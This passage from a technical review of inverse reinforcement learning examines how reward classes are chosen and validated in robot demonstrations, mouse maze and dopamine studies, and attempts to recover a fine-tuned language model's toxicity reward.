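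Varied demonstrations did not by themselves ensure a low loss. In the arbitrarily diverse set, cycling through all ten environments gave a loss of 19.59, hardly better than cloning a policy from one of them. Actively choosing the environments reduced the loss to 13.63. The active method concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, and on the most isolated one. In the uniformly diverse set, the choice mattered much less because the active method visited the ten environments about equally often. In a further set, where all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, all the methods had similar losses on the training environments.

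Active selection did slightly better without the initial cycling phase, although the theorem requires that phase. With the theorem's constants, it would take more than a billion demonstrations in these problems, whereas Villin and colleagues used about 33. The experiment therefore supports the selection rule but doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee.

A second experiment used 100 mazes with 49 squares each. Every maze in a set had the same starting square and the same three goals, with goal rewards between 0 and 1, but the walls were random. Active selection from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100, or one per maze. The two-phase method caught up after about 60. The worst case was over the same 100 mazes that the learner could choose from, so the experiment measured how efficiently the methods used demonstrations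 but did not test transfer to unseen mazes.

The active method often selected mazes for demonstrations in which the expert could not reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze moves at random if the layout is open, and the learner infers that the reachable squares all have the same reward. This inference depends on the model of the expert. A person in such a maze might stand still or follow a wall, and the learner would then infer preferences that the person does not have.

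### When no candidate class contains the true reward

In practice, the designer may not have a class that contains the true reward. SRM should still select the class with the best balance between fit and complexity, but the control simulation cannot test this because class 3 contains the true reward. Villin and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every state-action pair its own weight.

To see what could go wrong, suppose that 90% of the delivery robot's logged deliveries took place in the morning, and that the analyst has two reward classes, one with a weight for minutes and one with a weight for close passes. Neither contains the operator's reward, which depends on both. When the learned reward rates two routes equally, the planner picks either with equal probability. The table shows the regret per trip on the logged mix of deliveries and on a new mix split equally between mornings and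 afternoons.

| Class | Lowest risk | Regret, logged mix | Regret, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.558 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Close passes | 0.671 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

If each class has the same number of candidate weights, the counting penalties are equal, so with enough data SRM selects the minutes-only class, which is better for the logged mix but worse for the new one. The minutes-only reward makes mistakes on afternoons, but the log contains too few afternoons for these mistakes to raise the risk much.

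A small extension of the control simulation could measure how often this happens. The experimenter would add a fourth-order term to the true reward, so that none of the five classes contains that reward, and train a controller on the best reward from each class. Comparing the controllers' returns, in the original system and in one with different dynamics, would show whether SRM ranks the classes in a useful order. Repeating the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories would show whether the selected class grows with the data. Comparing SRM with selection by held-out likelihood would show whether the complexity penalty is worth computing.

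The expert model needs similar tests. Every expert in Villin and colleagues' simulations is soft-optimal with the temperature the learner assumes. None of the four sets of experiments includes an expert with a false belief about the environment, the case where a richer reward class can fit the log better and still lead to worse decisions.

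## Observation: human, animal and language-model behaviour

Researchers cannot directly observe the true reward behind real behaviour, but they can learn something about it by telling people what to aim for, making mice thirsty, or training a language model themselves. In the studies below, researchers choose the reward class either by hand or by comparing how well different classes predict held-out behaviour. None of the studies uses structural risk minimisation to make this choice.

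### People teaching a robot arm

A robot could misread a person who cares about something that the robot's reward class leaves out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for the robot to notice this. The paper's robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its reward is a weighted sum of three hand-picked features: speed, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop.

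They assume that a person produces the trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau\mid w,c)\propto\exp\big(c\,w\cdot\Phi(\tau)\big),\qquad\|w\|=1,$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ contains the feature totals and $w$ the weights. The number $c$, which they call situational confidence, is the inverse of the temperature in the earlier sections. The weights have length one because doubling $w$ and halving $c$ would otherwise give the same predictions. Many methods fix $c$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with $w$ by Bayes' rule.

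If some weights explain a demonstration well, the posterior concentrates on those weights and a high $c$. If the person is pursuing a missing feature, the trajectory looks inefficient under all weights, and only a low $c$ makes it reasonably likely. At $c=0$, every trajectory is equally likely whatever the weights, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about them. A low $c$ is therefore a sign that a feature may be missing, and it keeps the robot from learning the wrong weights.

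Whether low confidence warns of a missing feature depends on which situations the log covers. With as many mornings as afternoons in the delivery robot's log, the best weight in the minutes-only class is zero, which means zero confidence. If all the deliveries took place in the morning, both routes would have two close passes. Minutes alone would then predict the operator's choices as well as the true reward does, with a confidence of 0.5, and the fit would not reveal the missing feature.

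Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand, with a different instruction in each of four scenarios.

| Instruction | Feature in the class? | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in the laptop feature for some demonstrations, low for others |
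| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The method failed to detect the missing feature in part of the third scenario because some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The fourth scenario had the opposite problem. The table feature adds up the distance over the whole trajectory, so the best movement is to drop straight to the table and then slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and this registered as noise because the feature, though correctly named, did not measure what they meant by it.

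In a second experiment, another 12 people pushed the arm while it was moving. Updating the full posterior would have been too slow, so Bobu and colleagues compared each push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Their estimate of the confidence is

$$\hat c=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Pushing the cup straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so $\hat c$ is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also bring it closer to the table, but a much smaller push would have done that, so $\hat c$ is low. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature ($p=0.0017$).

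The main user study had 12 participants, each of whom corrected two versions of the robot without knowing how they differed. One version learned fully from every correction, while the other learned less from corrections that probably concerned a feature outside its feature set. The arm carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot's feature set included the relevant feature in half of the tasks. Participants saw the desired trajectory before they started, so Bobu and colleagues could measure how far the features of the robot's trajectory were from those of the desired one.

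When the feature was missing, the version that estimated confidence ended up closer to the desired trajectory ($p=0.001$). When the robot knew the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with this version in a questionnaire ($p=0.0046$), but they did not rate it significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction about the cup's angle does not teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

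The participants followed instructions, so the study could not test whether the class covers what people would want in their own kitchens. Low confidence could result from a missing feature or a clumsy movement and, as with any poor fit, it does not show which. Bobu and colleagues add that a more expressive class makes missing features harder to detect, because almost any single input will fit some reward in the class.

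### Mice in a maze

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analysed recordings of 20 mice moving freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 nodes. Ten were short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one corridor. The other ten were not short of water, and their maze had no port.

A mouse's goals can change during a trip, so Ashwood and colleagues let the reward change too. The reward at node $s$ and time $t$ is

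$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),$$

where each goal map $u_k$ assigns a value to every node and the weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ change gradually. For a trip of 20 steps, a separate reward for every node and step would require 2,540 numbers, while two maps require 294.

Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick out 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 of them and computed the likelihood of the other 40. The held-out likelihood levelled off at two maps, and a third map only repeated one of the others. One map had a high value at the water port and the other at the entrance, which was also the way home. The water port was more rewarding for about the first six seconds, and home was more rewarding after that. For the mice without a port, two maps again predicted best. One was a home map, and the other, an "explore" map, had a low value at home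 and higher values throughout the maze.

Comparing the two groups partly checks the inferred reward, since the algorithm assigned a high value to the port's location only for the mice that could drink there. No similar check exists for the explore map, because the experimenters did not control the mice's curiosity.

The evidence for exactly two maps is weaker. In a simulation with two true maps, models with two and three maps had equally high held-out likelihoods, so likelihood alone did not exclude a third map. Ashwood and colleagues chose the smaller number, which is an informal complexity penalty. They also used the same 40 trips to tune their model and to compare it with methods that assume a fixed reward, which gives their model some advantage. The difference between the methods was large enough that this advantage probably does not explain all of it, but a comparison on a third set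 of trips would have settled the question.

### Goals that switch

According to a later paper, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning For Interpretable Behavior Representation*, sudden switches between intentions describe animal behaviour better than gradual changes. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) built their SWIRL model on the same idea in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In this model, the mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward. The chance of switching modes depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on the nodes it has just visited.

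Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to the recordings of the thirsty mice, but used 238 segments of 500 steps instead of a selection of short, similar trips. They fitted the model to 80% of the segments and used the rest to compare two to five modes and histories of one to four nodes, including the current node. The likelihood levelled off only at four modes, and the four-node history gave the best predictions.

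The main results use three modes and a history of two nodes, although held-out likelihood did not select three modes. A fourth mode split exploration into two modes with similar rewards, and longer histories hardly changed the averaged reward maps or the division of the recordings into modes. These settings are therefore a sensible choice for a readable account of the behaviour. The comparison supports the claim that several rewards predict the mice's behaviour better than one and that recent history improves the prediction, but it does not show that a mouse has three goals.

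The history-dependent reward may reflect the mouse's beliefs about the water port instead of its preferences. In explore mode, a mouse at the port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues connect this with the port's limit of one water reward every 90 seconds. But a mouse that values only water would also leave if it knew that the port would stay dry for a while. The model's transition rule does not include the 90-second limit, so the reward has to account for the mouse's departure. If the port gave water continuously, a thirsty mouse might well stay, while a planner using the explore reward would still prefer to leave. The example of the operator who expects too few pedestrians involves the same confusion of beliefs with preferences.

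### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

A second dataset lets Ke and colleagues check their results against dopamine measurements as well as behaviour. Researchers recorded the movements of mice wandering around an empty arena, along with dopamine levels in part of the brain. The movements are divided into short units such as grooming, sniffing and pausing. The state is the current unit and the action is the next one. The dataset contains 159 sequences of 300 units each.

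In this dataset, adding history made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this is because they merged repeated units, which makes the time between steps vary. They chose five modes because the held-out likelihood levelled off there, but five was the largest number they compared.

SWIRL also predicted the movements better than a switching model that copies the transition probabilities without learning a reward. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour, but the difference in scores is not evidence that the mice were pursuing rewards. SWIRL's reward has a separate value for each pair of units, and the formula for compatible rewards shows that a class of such rewards can reproduce any policy that takes every action with positive probability. With the same modes and switching rule, the two models can therefore represent essentially the same behaviour,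 so the difference in their scores must come from how they were fitted.

The correlations between the inferred rewards and the dopamine levels in the five modes were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27, so the inferred rewards explain at most 23% of the variance in dopamine in any mode. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a distribution of rewards for each action instead of a single value, gives a correlation of about 0.3 for mean rewards in the same experiment. Dopamine is useful evidence because neither method uses it to fit the reward, but it does not measure the reward directly.

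These correlations also depend on which compatible reward the algorithm returns. Two of the five modes in SWIRL have high rewards for starting a pause and low rewards for ending one, and Ke and colleagues interpret them as inactive states. With their discount factor of 0.95, we can add 0.95 points to every move into a pause and subtract 1 point from every move out of it without changing any predicted choice. This is potential shaping with $f=-1$ for pausing and $f=0$ for everything else. Potential shaping can create or remove the pattern in the reward map and raise or lower the correlation with dopamine. The test would be fairer if the rule for choosing among compatible rewards were fixed before looking at the dopamine data.

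For continuous movement, even computing a reward map is difficult. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a model that covers both maze navigation and free movement, but its reward formula requires a value function that is tractable only in discrete settings, so the paper checks the inferred rewards only in the discrete experiments.

### Recovering the training reward of a language model

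Researchers who fine-tune a language model choose the reward, so they can test whether IRL can recover it from the model's output. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning from Failures*. They fine-tuned four models with 135 to 410 million parameters to produce less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and a penalty kept each model close to its original version.

For each model family, Patel and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs of completions, one from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model, and treated the fine-tuned model's completion as the preferred one. The reward class, which they chose in advance, was a two-layer neural network applied to sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from a fixed model.

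One of their two standard methods, maximum-entropy IRL, minimises the average of

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(o^-)-R(o^+)\big)},$$

where $R$ is the learned reward, $o^+$ the fine-tuned model's completion and $o^-$ the original model's. With unlimited data and a rich enough class, the minimiser is $\ln(\pi_E(o)/\pi_0(o))$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi_E$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the fine-tuned and original models. If $R^*$ is the training reward and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, this is ideally $R^*/\lambda$ up to a constant, for the same reason as with the delivery robot's penalised planner. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities could also compute this ratio directly, which would be a useful comparison.

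Patel and colleagues argue that IRL should put more emphasis on "failures", the pairs that the learned reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. Their method gives these pairs extra weight and stricter requirements. It finds them using the learned reward's margins or toxicity labels.

Giving failures more weight can also move the estimated reward away from the truth. Suppose the original model writes toxic text 40% of the time and the fine-tuned model 10% of the time. Then 36% of pairs have a toxic original and a clean fine-tuned completion, and 6% have the reverse. The standard method estimates the difference in reward between clean and toxic text as $\ln(36/6)=1.79$, which is correct. If the reversed pairs count three times as much, the estimate falls to 0.69, and if they count more than six times as much, toxic text gets the higher reward. Patel and colleagues start with a weight of 10 on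 failures but reduce it during training, so the final effect is hard to predict.

The table gives their results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward separates acceptable completions from unacceptable ones, and higher is better. The last column gives the distance between the learned and true rewards after adjusting for scale and average. It ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

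| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from margins | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from margins | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

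The best classifier is further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels had the lowest distance, but their table contradicts this. Only the versions that use toxicity labels reduced the distance, and an auditor who does not know the training objective would not know which labels to use.

Different rewards also fitted almost equally well. The two maximum-margin rewards without labels have nearly the same AUC (0.894 and 0.898), so a test of classification alone would hardly distinguish them, but their distances from the true reward are 0.686 and 0.850.

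Patel and colleagues also trained standard and failure-aware maximum-entropy IRL on the same pairs and compared them on 10,000 human-written comments. The failure-aware reward classified 82.5% correctly and the standard reward 77.0%. Only one of the two was right on 1,458 comments, so the choice of method matters in practice.

They then used the learned rewards to fine-tune an original model again, this time one with 360 million parameters. About 6% of completions were toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard reward and 4% with the true one. These results are stronger evidence than classification accuracy, because optimisation tends to exploit a reward's mistakes. But the experiment tests the reward mainly on toxicity, the one property the researchers already knew to look for. The prompts were also selected to provoke toxic text, so the data provide little evidence about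 other preferences the model may have learned.

Patel and colleagues give a theorem that the stricter requirements on failures leave fewer possible rewards. However, if a reward already ranks a pair correctly, multiplying it by a large enough constant satisfies any margin, so the requirements mostly restrict the reward's scale and leave almost every ranking of completions still possible. A smaller set of rewards also need not be closer to the true one, especially if some pairs are in the wrong order. The models were very small by current standards, and Patel and colleagues name models with more than 70 billion parameters as a next step.

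### What held-out behaviour can establish

Poor prediction of held-out behaviour can be strong evidence against a class of reward functions. A single fixed reward predicted the mice's behaviour much worse than changing rewards did, and choosing a different compatible reward could not fix this. Better prediction is also a good reason to prefer one class to another for forecasting similar behaviour. How far the forecasts extend depends on what the researchers held out. Both maze studies held out trajectories rather than whole animals, so they provide better evidence about further trips by the same mice than about a new mouse.

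Held-out behaviour cannot confirm the true reward, because compatible rewards predict it equally well. Even a perfect score would not distinguish the shaped rewards in the arena from the originals, or show whether the mouse leaves the water port because it likes leaving or because it knows the port is dry.

An intervention could settle some of these questions. In the maze, the entrance is both the way home and a junction that mice cross on their way to other corridors. Before opening a second exit at a distant node, researchers could record where the mice should go under each candidate reward. Mice that want to go home should start using the new exit when it is closer, while mice that value the junction itself should keep returning to it. To test whether mice leave after one drink because the port is dry, researchers could let water flow continuously and see whether the mice still leave once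 they have had time to notice.
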